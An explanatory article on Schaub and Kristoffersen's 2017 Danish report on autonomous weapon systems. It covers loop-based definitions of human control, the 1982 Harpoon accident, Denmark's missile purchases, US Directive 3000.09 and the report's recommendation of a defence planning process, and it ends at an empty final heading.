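# "In, On, or Out of the Loop?": Schaub and Kristoffersen's 2017 Report on Denmark and Autonomous Weapon Systems

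## What is the report, and why was it written?

*In, On, or Out of the Loop?* is a 45-page report on Denmark and autonomous weapon systems, which are weapons that can find and attack targets without a person directing each step. Gary Schaub Jr., a defence researcher, and Jens Wenzel Kristoffersen, a Danish naval officer, wrote it. Both worked at the Centre for Military Studies, a University of Copenhagen research unit that advises Denmark's defence ministry and the political parties behind the country's defence agreements. The Centre published the report on 24 February 2017. Schaub and Kristoffersen had also written a paper of the same title and length for the International Studies Association's annual conference, held in Baltimore that week.

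Schaub and Kristoffersen's central finding is that Denmark and many of its allies already have automatic, automated or autonomous weapons, but Denmark, like most other advanced democracies, has no comprehensive policy on them. They suggest that Danish decision-makers use a defence planning process to settle questions of principle. The process could also cover how the armed forces acquire and use such weapons and organise command over them. This account of their argument is based on the abstract, the Centre's summary and press release, and the bibliography, not the full text.

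The claim that Denmark already has these weapons covers a wide class. "Automatic", "automated" and "autonomous" are grades of sophistication in how a weapon responds to its surroundings, and a country that owned only the simplest grade would still fit the description. The finding does not mean that Denmark had "killer robots" in 2017, but the policy question was already a practical one because Danish forces held weapons that carried out some functions unaided. Six years later, the Centre for Military Studies' *International Humanitarian Law and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2023) still described Denmark as "largely" silent on the subject.

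### The basic terms

An autonomous weapon system can select targets and engage (attack) them without further human action once a person has activated it. Definitions vary in wording. Drone Wars UK's *Meaning-less human control* (2021) gives one from the British roboticist Noel Sharkey, who describes systems that can "track, identify and attack" once activated.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on what it does and has little to do with whether anyone is on board. An uncrewed drone flown from another continent falls outside the definition if its pilot chooses the target and releases the missile. An air defence battery with soldiers standing beside it may fall inside the definition if its computer can detect an incoming aircraft, decide to attack it and fire while the crew only watches.

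Weapons of this kind have a long history, which makes the finding about Denmark's allies less surprising. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2021), a Washington think tank, traces part of that history to SAGE, an American air defence network of the 1950s. SAGE showed its operators which defences within range could intercept an approaching aircraft, and the operators then ordered the attack. Later it could send updates straight to the "shooters" with no person in between. The US Navy began work on a smaller version for its ships in 1956. CNAS writes that the American military eventually deployed weapons that could perform every function in an engagement autonomously.

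Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to conduct a weapons review, which determines whether international law would forbid the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. A reviewer can examine a rifle and leave the judgement about each shot to the soldier. An autonomous weapon takes over part of that judgement, including telling fighters from civilians, so the reviewer has to assess how well the weapon does it. The University of Copenhagen's *Autonomous and AI-enabled weapons systems in Danish weapons reviews* identifies several difficulties specific to these systems, which it attributes to their complexity and their ability to act without human input after activation.

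A review is narrower than a policy because it addresses only a legal question about one weapon. It doesn't settle whether a country wants weapons of that sort at all, what it would use them for, or which commander would be responsible for them. Denmark could have reviewed every weapon it bought and still lacked the policy Schaub and Kristoffersen were asking for.

The other legal forum is the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1980. It bans or restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, including those on incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members can add a protocol when they find a new weapon objectionable, which is why the CCW became the place to discuss autonomous weapons. But they decide by consensus, so a few governments can block a rule that most want.

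Many participants in those talks have proposed "meaningful human control" as the standard. Article 36, a British disarmament group that shares its name with the treaty provision, brought the phrase into the debate in 2013. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes explained the idea in a briefing paper for the group in April 2016. They started from two premises. The first is that a machine should not apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses "fire" because a computer prompts them to, without understanding the situation, is not in control in any sense that matters, and the word "meaningful" is there to exclude such cases.

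How much a person must know and how much time they need remained in dispute. This vagueness probably helped the phrase spread, because governments could endorse it without agreeing on what it required of them. Schaub and Kristoffersen also adopted it. The Centre for Military Studies' press release for the report, *New Report on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2017), quotes them as saying that the policy challenge is to maintain such control, above all over selecting and engaging targets. They seek it in "procedures and command structures" as well as in technology.

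### The authors

Schaub's background was in air power. He taught strategy at the US Air War College before joining the Centre for Military Studies in December 2011. CCME's *Dr. Gary Schaub, Jr*, a biographical page from an American association of military educators, lists a doctorate in public and international affairs from the University of Pittsburgh. He left in August 2019 for a Pentagon post advising on officer education, according to the Centre's *CMS Senior Researcher appointed to Pentagon Post* (2019).

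Schaub's closest earlier work to the 2017 report is a study of drones, *Long Time Coming*. In it, Schaub, Kristensen and Pradhan-Blach (2014) compared how the United States, Britain, France and Denmark had developed unmanned aircraft and brought them into service. They concluded that drones had taken some 60 years to become effective and that armed forces had found them hard to operate and maintain. Of the 65 Predators that the United States had built by early 2002, 23 had crashed. They warned against expecting a cheap substitute for all kinds of modern aircraft, and doubted that the spread of drones would profoundly change the nature of war.

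The study also described the Danish political setting in which Schaub and Kristoffersen would write. Danish soldiers had flown small unarmed drones in Afghanistan for several years. At a seminar in September 2013, spokespersons from the Social Democrats, the Social Liberals and Venstre, a centre-right party, agreed that the Danish forces should pursue unmanned systems, even armed ones. At the same time, Danish politicians were criticising American drone strikes in Pakistan. A companion report from the Centre for Military Studies, *Unmanned and Unarmed* (January 2014), dealt with how the government should approach investment in drones. The study and its companion concern aircraft without a crew, while the 2017 report moved on to what a weapon does without human direction.

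In 2016, Schaub co-edited a book on private military companies, which the Centre for Military Studies describes in its annual report, *Center for Militære Studier 2016*. The book is about how states try to keep control of force after handing some of it to contractors. Autonomous weapons raise a similar problem, except that the state hands the task to a machine.

Kristoffersen had a background as a serving officer and worked as a military analyst. In July 2016 he published a plain-language guide to NATO's missile defence, which the Centre for Military Studies listed as its second most downloaded report of that year. His later *Ny missilteknologi i en forandret verden* (Kristoffersen, 2023) covers new missile technology and its spread.

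### Who paid for it

Denmark sets its defence spending through multi-year defence agreements between the government and other parties in parliament. The parties to one of these agreements decided to create the Centre, which opened on 1 April 2010. It replaced an institute at the Royal Danish Defence College, moving the work from a military academy to a university. An international panel that evaluated the Centre put its annual budget at about 10 million kroner, most of it from the defence agreement (Centre for Military Studies, 2013). Parliament had already fixed the funding for 2013 to 2017, the period in which Schaub and Kristoffersen wrote.

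The research was therefore meant to advise the people who paid for it. The safeguard is the arm's-length principle, under which a public body may pay for research and help choose the subject but has no say over the findings. According to the preface of *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen 2025), a later study in the same line of publications, the Centre works under university guidelines that include academic freedom and the arm's-length principle, and its studies do not express the views of the government or the armed forces. The 2014 drone study already had a similar disclaimer about official views.

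The report is advice written for a particular client, not a statement of Danish policy, and its criticism that a policy is missing comes from outside the ministry. It belongs to a series whose studies end with recommendations to Danish decision-makers, so it is likely to be more useful to someone who wants to know what a defence ministry could do next than to someone who wants to know whether autonomous weapons are morally acceptable at all.

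The 2013 panel saw a risk to the Centre's independence, but more from the pace of work than from the source of its money. It warned that a small staff answering each new political demand could drift into consultancy based on old research and would find it hard to remain an independent voice in the national debate. To counter this, it recommended closer ties with researchers abroad. The panel was otherwise impressed by the quality of the Centre's work and reported no case of interference.

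### The debate from 2014 to 2016

When Schaub and Kristoffersen wrote their report, autonomous weapons had been on the diplomatic agenda for about three years. In April 2013, Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, had called on states to suspend work on lethal autonomous robots until they had agreed on rules. The same month, a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots to seek a treaty banning such weapons.

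The CCW's members discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva in May 2014, April 2015 and April 2016. At these informal expert meetings, governments, lawyers and engineers could compare definitions and raise objections, but they had no mandate to negotiate a treaty. Denmark's disarmament ambassador made a statement at the 2015 meeting. In December 2016 the members agreed to set up a formal group of governmental experts, which would begin work the following year. Governments that had so far been able to listen would now face more pressure to state their positions, and Denmark's lack of a general policy became more awkward.

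In July 2015, AI and robotics researchers also called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". They warned of an arms race in an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking signed the letter, which brought the issue into the general press.

The American military, by contrast, was moving toward greater autonomy. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, was promoting what the Pentagon called the Third Offset. The name refers to two earlier periods in which the United States had used technology to make up for an opponent's greater numbers, first with nuclear weapons and later with precision-guided ones. Work argued that Russia and China were catching up in guided weapons, and that the next advantage would come from robotics, autonomy and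 closer teamwork between people and machines. The bibliography that the Centre for Military Studies published with the report lists five of his speeches from August 2014 to June 2015, including one on what the strategy meant for allies. According to the Danish Institute for International Studies, the US Department of Defense earmarked 18 billion dollars for research and development in autonomous systems for 2016 to 2020.

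Unlike most of its allies, the Pentagon also had rules for such weapons. A November 2012 directive required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". NATO had begun to study the question too. In 2014 its Allied Command Transformation, the headquarters for developing future forces, published a volume for defence policymakers with chapters on defining autonomy and the law that applies to it.

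Denmark is a small ally that buys American equipment and fights in American-led coalitions, so it is likely to end up working with whatever autonomy the United States builds into its weapons, whether or not Denmark has settled its own view on the matter. Danish forces had used American-made drones in Afghanistan, and they had depended on allied drones to find targets during the 2011 air campaign over Libya. In 2016 Denmark chose the American F-35 as its next fighter, its largest military purchase in recent times. Schaub gave evidence on other countries' experience of such purchases at a parliamentary hearing that May.

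Denmark's upcoming defence negotiations probably influenced the timing as well. The existing defence agreement ran out at the end of 2017, and in its annual report for 2016 the Centre expected the autumn negotiations over the next one to dominate Danish defence policy that year. The report, which proposed a planning process, came out in February, several months before the parties began negotiating.

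## How does the report define autonomy and human control?

Schaub and Kristoffersen place weapons on two scales. The first is the weapon's sophistication, which rises from automatic to automated to autonomous. The second is the person's relation to the "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. A person in the loop controls the weapon directly, a person on the loop manages it, and a person out of the loop supervises it. The Centre for Military Studies gives the same definitions in its summary of the report but names no example weapons for them.

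### Sophistication and control

The American analysts Scharre and Horowitz discussed the same three grades of behaviour in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015). They apply "automatic" to devices that respond in a simple, mechanical way, such as toasters, trip wires and mines. An "automated" machine, such as a self-driving car, follows more complex rules. Some people reserve "autonomous" for machines that learn or direct themselves, so an engineer could not predict their behaviour directly from the code. One example is a robot that taught itself to walk. The boundaries are unclear, so people may disagree about where a given machine belongs.

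"Autonomous" therefore has two meanings in this debate. It can mean the highest level of sophistication, but an "autonomous weapon system" is any weapon that selects and engages targets by itself. A simple sea mine that explodes when a ship passes over it ranks only as automatic in sophistication, but it fits the second meaning because no person decides to attack that particular ship.

The mine combines the simplest behaviour with almost no human involvement, so a weapon's sophistication doesn't determine how much humans are involved in its use. A highly sophisticated system, such as one that had learned to recognise tanks in drone footage, could still require an officer to approve each attack.

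An upgrade can also change a weapon's abilities without changing the crew's role. The Danish navy introduced the Harpoon, an American anti-ship missile, in 1979. According to navalhistory.dk, a Danish naval history site, Denmark and Canada were the first countries outside the United States to adopt a version that had satellite-aided navigation and could also attack targets on land. Better navigation did not in itself require the crew to stop choosing the target.

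A restriction on only the most sophisticated weapons would not cover mines, and a government that required a person in the loop could still buy very sophisticated weapons.

### What "out of the loop" means

CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015) is the text of a talk that Paul Scharre, who ran the think tank's programme on future warfare, gave to delegates in April 2015. Scharre also separated a machine's intelligence from its relation to a person. In his scheme, a machine with a person in the loop stops and waits for the person to act. With a person on the loop, it carries on without waiting, but the person can stop it. With a person out of the loop, it acts and the person cannot intervene.

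Schaub and Kristoffersen write in their abstract that a person out of the loop *supervises* the weapon. Scharre uses "supervised" when a person is on the loop and can halt the weapon. The difference would matter if a government used either term in a policy. If Denmark promised never to use a weapon with a person out of the loop, Scharre's definition would rule out weapons that nobody can stop, but the abstract's might also rule out a ship's air defences that fire by themselves while an officer watches and can switch them off. If Denmark promised that every weapon would be "supervised", Scharre's readers would expect someone to be able to stop each weapon, while Schaub and Kristoffersen's readers might not.

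Supervising could mean watching the weapon with the power to stop it, in which case "managing" must involve something more active, such as assigning its tasks. It could also mean supervising from a distance, where people set the weapon's rules, decide where and when to use it and answer for the results, but can't stop a particular attack. The abstract is compatible with either reading, but the second fits better with Schaub and Kristoffersen's emphasis on procedures and command.

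At least 30 countries had or were developing defences that can fire at incoming rockets and missiles without waiting for approval, because a person could not react in time. Scharre and Horowitz point out that, for the same reason, a supervisor with an off switch may be too late to prevent a wrong engagement and may only be able to prevent the next one. Denmark is not among the 30 countries they list, though they present the list as a minimum. Schaub and Kristoffersen's finding about Danish weapons need not depend on such defences, since an ordinary homing missile also performs some functions by itself.

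In his talk, Scharre added a third dimension, the task that the machine performs, and called it the most important. A toaster and a mine are equally simple, but a fault in a mine can sink a ship. Schaub and Kristoffersen don't include a third scale in their abstract, but they make a similar point by saying that human control matters most over the selection and engagement of targets.

A person can be in the loop for some of a weapon's functions and out of it for others. Many homing missiles steer themselves after launch and cannot be recalled, but Scharre and Horowitz still count the person as in the loop for selecting the target if that person chose it before firing. Their earliest example is the Wren, a German torpedo of the Second World War. The submarine's crew found a ship and aimed at it, and the torpedo ran straight for 400 metres before it began to steer toward the noise of a ship's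 propeller.

Schaub and Kristoffersen treat loitering munitions differently from homing missiles. A loitering munition flies a search pattern over a wide area and attacks whatever matches a general class of target, such as enemy radars, so its operator doesn't know which particular target it will hit. The two kinds of weapon differ largely in how widely and how long they search. Crews who fire a homing missile rely on its narrow field of view and short search to keep other ships or aircraft out of its path.

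### The Harpoon accident of 1982

The report's bibliography lists two official inquiry reports on the accidental launch of a Danish Harpoon missile. Schaub and Kristoffersen do not classify the missile in their abstract, but their scales can be applied to it.

On 6 September 1982 the frigate *Peder Skram* was on its way to a NATO exercise. Balsved recounts in *Missile Incident at Lumsaas* that Commander Henning G. Olsen, the Danish navy's leading Harpoon expert, was testing the missile system after replacing several parts. At 11:28 a missile left its launcher. It flew 34 kilometres at low altitude, cut several power lines and exploded four minutes later among holiday cottages in north-western Zealand. The blast destroyed four cottages and damaged almost 130 others, but injured nobody. According to the manuals, the missile could not launch unless someone turned a special key in the control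 panel, but the key was in the captain's safe.

In normal use, a Harpoon crew chooses a target, programs the flight and fires, so a person would be in the loop until launch. The missile's behaviour is then automated, as it follows its program and later switches on its seeker, the sensor that searches for the target. After launch, the crew of the *Peder Skram* could only wait to learn where the missile would land, so they were out of the loop in Scharre's sense.

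The accident differed from normal use because nobody had chosen a target or decided to fire before the launch. The missile hadn't selected a target either, because it hit a group of trees before its active search began. People lost control of the weapon, but autonomous targeting wasn't the cause. The Harpoon was designed to have a person in the loop, and some failure of equipment or procedure let it launch without that person's decision.

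Whether a technical fault or human error caused the launch remained in dispute. The navy's judge advocate first told Olsen it was a technical fault, but a week later the head of the Naval Material Command blamed human error. An official inquiry then held Olsen solely responsible for departing from the manual and failing to respond to warning lights. A second inquiry, in 1984, still found him at fault but reduced the charges to almost nothing. Balsved is openly sceptical of the official version. An American destroyer had accidentally launched a Harpoon during a similar test in July 1981, but the Danish navy didn't know about that accident. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, had warned the US Navy of the risk. It later paid Denmark the same amount that the government had agreed to pay the cottage owners.

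In February 1984 the small Left Socialist party introduced a motion in the Danish parliament to remove "uncontrollable missiles". At the first reading on 29 March, according to the official record, Folketingstidende (1984), the defence minister declined to take sides in the pending court case but conceded that safety "in the broadest sense" had not been good enough. The navy had disconnected the firing cables on its Harpoon units on the evening of the accident. A Social Liberal speaker pointed out a problem with sorting weapons by how controllable they are. Either all missiles are uncontrollable in some way, or parliament divides them into two groups and thereby approves some of them as safe.

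The Danish navy had another problem with a Harpoon missile in 2024. AP's *Denmark says a navy missile with a tech error might launch unintentionally* describes a test on another frigate, the *Niels Juel*, that activated a missile's booster rocket, which the crew could not at first disable. The military said the missile would not explode.

### The Naval Strike Missile

Denmark gave Harpoons to Ukraine and replaced them with the Naval Strike Missile, made by the Norwegian company Kongsberg. Naval News' *Royal Danish Navy Selects NSM* dates the contract to 6 March 2025. Kongsberg said it was worth 2.1 billion Norwegian kroner and that the missiles are for the Iver Huitfeldt-class frigates. Naval Today's *Kongsberg secures €100M deal to provide NSM coastal defense system for Denmark* (2025) reported that Denmark also ordered a coastal defence version for more than 100 million euros. The purchases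 came eight years after Schaub and Kristoffersen wrote, so classifying the missile again means applying their scheme.

The missile looks for its target with an infrared camera and compares the image with a database on board. Kongsberg calls this "Autonomous Target Recognition" on its product page, *Naval Strike Missile (NSM)*, and claims that it ensures a hit on the correct target. The company's use of "autonomous" doesn't settle the missile's grade of autonomy, because matching an image against stored criteria is rule-based behaviour, which Scharre and Horowitz would probably call automated. "Correct" also has a narrow meaning here, since an infrared image may show that a ship is of the right class but not that its crew has just offered to surrender.

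Before launch, the person's position in the loop depends on the mission plan. In a data sheet for the air-launched version, Kongsberg (2023) describes planning software that lets the user set the route and the criteria for recognising a target, down to the class of ship. Naval Strike Missile operators can also mark zones where the missile may or may not attack and limit the area it searches. If an officer has found a particular ship and draws these limits tightly around it, the officer is in the loop for selecting the target. If the officer enters only a class of ship and a large search area, the missile might find several ships that match, and the officer would not know which one it would hit. That would bring it closer to a loitering munition. A weapons review that examined only the hardware would miss this difference, which depends on how the navy plans to use the missile.

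It is less clear what a person can do after launch. Kongsberg describes the air-launched version as "fire-and-forget". But Defense Industry Daily's *Kongsberg’s NSM/JSM Anti-Ship & Strike Missile Attempts to Fit in Small F-35* mentions a data link that lets operators reprogram the missile in flight if its target disappears or a more important one appears. With such a link, a person could stay on the loop for as long as the connection held. Neither Kongsberg nor Naval News mentions a data link when describing the Danish purchase. Without one, the crew would be out of the loop, in Scharre's sense, until impact. At the range and speeds Naval News gives, the flight could take about 14 to 17 minutes, long enough for a ferry to sail into the area.

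### Control through institutions

Neither scale covers the people who wrote the Harpoon manual, or the failure to pass a warning about the missile to the Danish navy. Schaub and Kristoffersen's account of control extends beyond the loop and includes both. They write in their abstract that Western militaries always use force within an institutionalised process, which ensures that the violence is lawful. That process includes the procedures and command structures they stress.

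On this view, a missile that nobody can recall may still be under human control, because a commander has approved the target, a lawyer has checked it, and an officer has limited where the missile can search. In a talk published by CNAS, Scharre made the related point that even an autonomous weapon would operate under programming and rules of engagement that people had written. This view is useful to Denmark, a small country that buys its missiles abroad and can change its own procedures far more easily than it can redesign a foreign weapon.

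But "ensures" is a strong word. In September 2016 the American-led coalition against Islamic State bombed Syrian government troops by mistake, and Danish F-16s took part. The report's bibliography includes several press articles on the strike. The headline of one, an *Air Force Times* article on the investigation, attributes the strike to mistakes and "confirmation bias", the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes.

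The strike is a hard case for the institutional account because autonomous weapons were not to blame. Pilots flew the Danish aircraft, and the coalition had a chain of command and procedures for approving targets. It still attacked the wrong army, and it stopped only after Russian officials warned that it might be hitting Syrian soldiers. The strike does not refute the claim about lawfulness, since a mistaken attack is not necessarily unlawful. But it shows that an institution can have people at every stage and still fail to give them an accurate understanding of what they are attacking, which meaningful control requires.

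Part of the control over the Danish aircraft also lay outside Denmark. Two days after the strike, the Danish newspaper *Berlingske* reported that Danish targets in Syria were closely coordinated with the United States, and in another headline it quoted the defence minister as saying "we don't know what happened". If software took over more of the target identification, a false belief could pass through such a system faster, with fewer people in a position to doubt it. An institution can at least investigate its errors and change its procedures, but this only improves control over later strikes.

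### When the operator's control is only nominal

Air defence crews have worked with automated systems for decades, so their experience offers a longer record than a single strike. Ingvild Bode of the University of Southern Denmark and Tom Watts of the University of Hertfordshire examined 28 automated air defence systems for *Meaning-less human control*, which Drone Wars UK published jointly with Bode's university. They found that the gradual addition of automated and autonomous features had reduced meaningful human control in specific decisions to use force. An officer may have seconds to accept or reject a computer's judgement about an approaching aircraft, and may know little about that aircraft beyond what the same computer displays. The officer then formally makes the decision but has almost no basis for disagreeing with the computer.

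Bode and Watts also analysed well-known failures, including the shooting down of a Ukrainian airliner over Iran in January 2020. Their evidence is qualitative, and a study of prominent failures can't show how often crews correctly overrule the machine. Their findings are still a serious problem for any policy that uses the loop as its test of human control, because a person can be in or on the loop and contribute very little.

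The study also complicates Schaub and Kristoffersen's reliance on institutions. Bode and Watts argue that air defence has set a poor precedent for what counts as meaningful human control. If armed forces treat a hurried confirmation as normal, it can become the accepted standard without anyone choosing it, and the procedures meant to maintain control can then weaken it.

In 2023 Bode and Watts extended the work to loitering munitions. Their recommendations, published by the University of Southern Denmark, include keeping munitions that function as autonomous weapons out of populated areas. They also want states to release more detail about operators' training and their control over specific targeting decisions. Without this information, outsiders cannot tell whether a weapon's operator is able to judge an attack.

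The policy brief *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* extends the problem beyond the single operator. Decisions about targets can involve many people and networked systems in several places, which the brief calls "distributed agency". It treats this as a basic operational, ethical and legal challenge rather than a technical problem with a ready solution. The officer who is responsible for an attack under the chain of command may have shaped only a small part of the decision.

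In January 2026 the University of Southern Denmark's Center for War Studies published further work linked to AutoPractices, an EU project that Bode led from June 2024 to December 2025. The project was about how to govern AI in weapons "from the bottom up", through practices that sustain and strengthen human control. Schaub and Kristoffersen had also looked to procedures, but addressed their advice to top decision-makers.

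## What did the report recommend for Denmark?

Schaub and Kristoffersen recommended a process for making policy on autonomous weapons rather than a rule about them. Denmark already had a 2015 diplomatic statement and a new military manual on international law to build on.

### Denmark's position before the report

Denmark first gave its views on autonomous weapons on 13 April 2015, when its disarmament ambassador, Susanne Rumohr Hækkerup, made a statement on the opening day of that year's CCW meeting in Geneva. Kayser and Denk (2017) quote the statement's main points in *Keeping Control*, a survey of European positions for the Dutch peace organisation PAX. Denmark believed that nobody had yet deployed lethal autonomous weapons, but warned against complacency. It wanted every use of force to remain under meaningful human control and to comply with international humanitarian law, which requires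 armed forces to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid excessive harm to civilians and take precautions when they attack.

According to *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2015), the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' record of the meeting, 32 countries spoke in the opening debate, and 18, including Denmark, expressed interest in meaningful human control. France called the concept too vague.

The Danish principles left a good deal undecided. Sweden, which supported meaningful human control, said that humans should never be "out of the loop" in decisions to use force against people. The Netherlands also supported meaningful human control, but accepted weapons that find their own targets, as long as people have set the target criteria and decided to deploy the weapon. A Danish officer could not have told from the 2015 statement alone which of these views Denmark shared.

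The claim that nobody had deployed such weapons also depended on the definition of "autonomous". The Dutch government counted the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, as an existing autonomous weapon. Britain reserved the word for machines that could understand "higher-level intent", and concluded that lethal autonomous weapons did not exist and perhaps never would. Denmark is not among the ten European states whose approaches to the definition Kayser and Denk compare, or among the states whose views on a ban or on weapons reviews they describe.

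At the same 2015 meeting, Human Rights Watch (2015) asked governments to explain how they kept control over targeting in the highly autonomous weapons they already had, and how these weapons differed from fully autonomous ones. Nothing that Kayser and Denk quote from the Danish statement answers those questions. The statement also didn't commit Denmark to staying in the debate. Human Rights Watch (2017) pointed out that Denmark was absent when the formal UN talks opened in November 2017.

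The Danish Ministry of Defence's *Military Manual* (2016) was the country's first, and was requested by the parties to the 2010–2014 defence agreement. Schaub and Kristoffersen list the December 2015 draft in their bibliography. The manual explains to Danish forces on international operations which law applies to them. Its weapons chapter covers prohibited weapons, such as chemical weapons, anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers, then lawful ones, including cyber weapons, and ends with a section on weapons reviews. It has no section on autonomous weapons, so they came under the general rules and the duty to review any new weapon.

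The statement was for diplomats, and the manual was for soldiers and their legal advisers. Neither gave procurement officials a position on how much autonomy to accept in a weapon.

### The planning mechanism and its four topics

The report cautiously recommends that Danish decision-makers "consider adopting a defence planning mechanism" to analyse autonomous systems and "clarify matters of principle and general Danish policy". The topics "could include" a process for considering the acquisition, integration and use of weapons with autonomous functions, and suitable command and control arrangements. Neither the abstract nor the Centre for Military Studies' summary specifies who would run the mechanism or when it should report, sets out competing policy options, or names any weapon that Denmark should buy or refuse.

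Defence planning usually starts with the tasks a government wants its armed forces to perform. Planners compare those tasks with the country's existing forces, then propose what to buy or reorganise. Using this process for autonomy would mean making one decision for all the armed forces, rather than settling the matter bit by bit, by default, with each purchase.

Denmark would have to decide what it must know about a weapon before signing a contract. The defence ministry (Forsvarsministeriet) answered part of this question in its 2018 circular on weapons reviews, *Cirkulære om folkeretlig vurdering*. The circular bars authorities from signing a contract for a new weapon, or approving it for operations, without written documentation of whether the weapon needs a legal review and what any review found. Officials may draw on the manufacturer's information or another country's review, but these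 cannot replace a Danish one. If a review leads to restrictions, officials must explain how they will pass these on to the weapon's users and enforce them.

The circular doesn't mention autonomy. Reviewers of an autonomous weapon would need to know how reliably its software recognises targets, and Belgium told the CCW that states would probably have to get this information from industry. That is a particular problem for a country that buys its missiles abroad. The University of Copenhagen's study of weapons reviews recommends that Denmark adjust its procedure. Iben Yde, a legal adviser who co-wrote the military manual's chapter on naval operations, pointed out in 2021 that no international rule expressly bans or limits autonomy in weapons. Without such a rule, national reviews matter more for stopping unlawful weapons.

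Integration is about how a new weapon would work with Denmark's existing crews, ships and allied networks. Kuptel and Williams warn in *Autonomy in Defence Systems* (2014), multinational guidance listed in the report's bibliography, that autonomy can reduce the number of commands an operator has to send but make a weapon more dependent on other data links, such as those to outside sensors. Denmark would have to decide how far its weapons may act on data that an ally collected and no Dane has checked. Trabucco and Larsen, writing in 2025 about AI in command systems, advised Denmark to build its own expertise and to work with NATO and industry so that its systems are compatible with those of its allies.

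A policy on use would set out the missions, places and targets for which commanders may use a weapon. The mission matters because the law changes with it. Soldiers in an armed conflict may attack people because they are enemy fighters, but in law enforcement, human rights law permits deadly force only because of what a person is doing. Kuptel and Williams conclude that an autonomous weapon used for law enforcement would have to assess how immediate the danger is and whether less force would be enough, and that a weapon that cannot do this needs human operators. Danish forces have done both kinds of work, in Afghanistan and in anti-piracy operations off the Horn of Africa. The same weapon on the same ship might therefore need different rules on different deployments.

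Command and control arrangements determine who may activate a weapon, who can stop it and who answers for a mistake. In the Dutch view, responsibility lies primarily with the commander who decides to deploy an autonomous weapon and the soldier who activates it, because nobody chooses the specific target. In a coalition, the commander may come from one country and the soldier from another. Denmark would have to decide whether its own limits still apply when an allied officer gives the order.

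### The American directive

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012, is the most developed national policy in the report's bibliography. It separates autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Unless an exemption applies, an autonomous weapon needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. In 2012 the three were the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary responsible for acquisition, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The deputy secretary of defense could waive the review in an urgent case.

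Three kinds of weapon did not need this approval:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- defences that protect crewed ships and bases from sudden or massed attacks, provided that a person supervises them and they do not select people as targets;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic means, such as jamming, against equipment.

Kuptel and Williams note that the directive covers guided munitions and both crewed and uncrewed platforms, but excludes mines, cyber weapons and manually guided munitions.

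Under the American directive, a missile fired at a ship that an officer has chosen would be semi-autonomous and would not need special approval. Nor would a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself, as long as a sailor supervises it. A loitering munition would need approval. The directive does not cover sea mines. A Danish government that adopted these categories would be accepting American judgements about which risks deserve a minister's attention.

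The directive is meant to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended attacks. It doesn't ban any type of weapon or require a person in the loop. Senior officials can approve a weapon that nobody can call back if they are satisfied with its testing, legality and the human judgement involved in its use.

The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023. The new version kept the two rounds of approval and the wording about "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it changed the approving officials, set up a working group to support them and added the department's ethical principles for AI. It also extended the exemption for supervised defences to those protecting uncrewed vehicles and vessels from equipment such as drones and missiles.

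The revised directive was still American policy in early 2026, when the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic clashed over military use of the company's models. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Schneider interviewed Michael Horowitz, who had overseen the office that rewrote the directive and had earlier written about autonomy with Scharre. Horowitz doubted that a weapon run by a large language model would pass the Pentagon's review. But he also said that the directive governs how the Pentagon develops and fields weapons, and isn't what keeps people involved in battlefield decisions. Separate rules on the use of force, tied to international law, govern how commanders use the weapons.

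Schneider asked how much such rules are worth if political leaders ignore them. Horowitz replied that the problem would then be the Pentagon not following the law, which isn't specific to AI. The answer is reasonable, but it means that any such policy depends on the institution that applies it, as Schaub and Kristoffersen's account of human control does.

Of the four Danish topics, the directive deals mainly with acquisition. If Denmark copied the directive, it would still have to do much of the work on integration, use and command.

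### The multinational guidance of 2014

Kuptel and Williams discuss more of those topics but reach conclusions on fewer. Their guidance came from a project that NATO's Allied Command Transformation led with seven countries, including the United States, Britain, Poland and Finland. Denmark was neither a contributor nor an observer. The nonbinding guidance was meant to help senior officials plan for the following five years.

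Kuptel and Williams would prefer people to avoid the term "autonomous system", because autonomy belongs to particular functions, such as navigation, rather than to a whole machine. They compare the term to calling a vehicle "radio-enabled", which made sense only while radios were new. They want officials to ask which decision a machine is taking over and how much control a person keeps. Schaub and Kristoffersen's recommendation similarly refers to "weapon systems with autonomous functions".

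Kuptel and Williams suggest judging how much human control a function needs by looking at the type of decision, the command relationship between person and machine, the operating environment, the harm a wrong decision would cause and the military benefit. For example, software that chooses a ship's route in open water might need little supervision, but choosing targets near a port with the same level of supervision would carry far greater risks. The guidance does not include weights for these factors, so two governments could use the list and reach different policies.

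Kuptel and Williams found too little evidence to claim that autonomy generally saves money, and told officials to examine each system's lifetime costs. They recommended that states consider designing systems to record data and allow audits, which would help show whether their use was lawful. They also said policy should clearly divide responsibility for unintended harm between designer, commander and operator. Because a machine cannot refuse an illegal order as a soldier can, they suggested technical limits on what it can do and higher-level approval for certain tasks.

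Schaub and Kristoffersen concluded that existing law does not forbid states from delegating military functions to machines, provided that the machines can perform them lawfully. They saw no need for a special treaty on state responsibility. But they wanted people to keep control of decisions about unintended harm to civilians until machines could make such judgements reliably, which they considered far beyond the technology of 2014.

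### Recommending a process without an outcome

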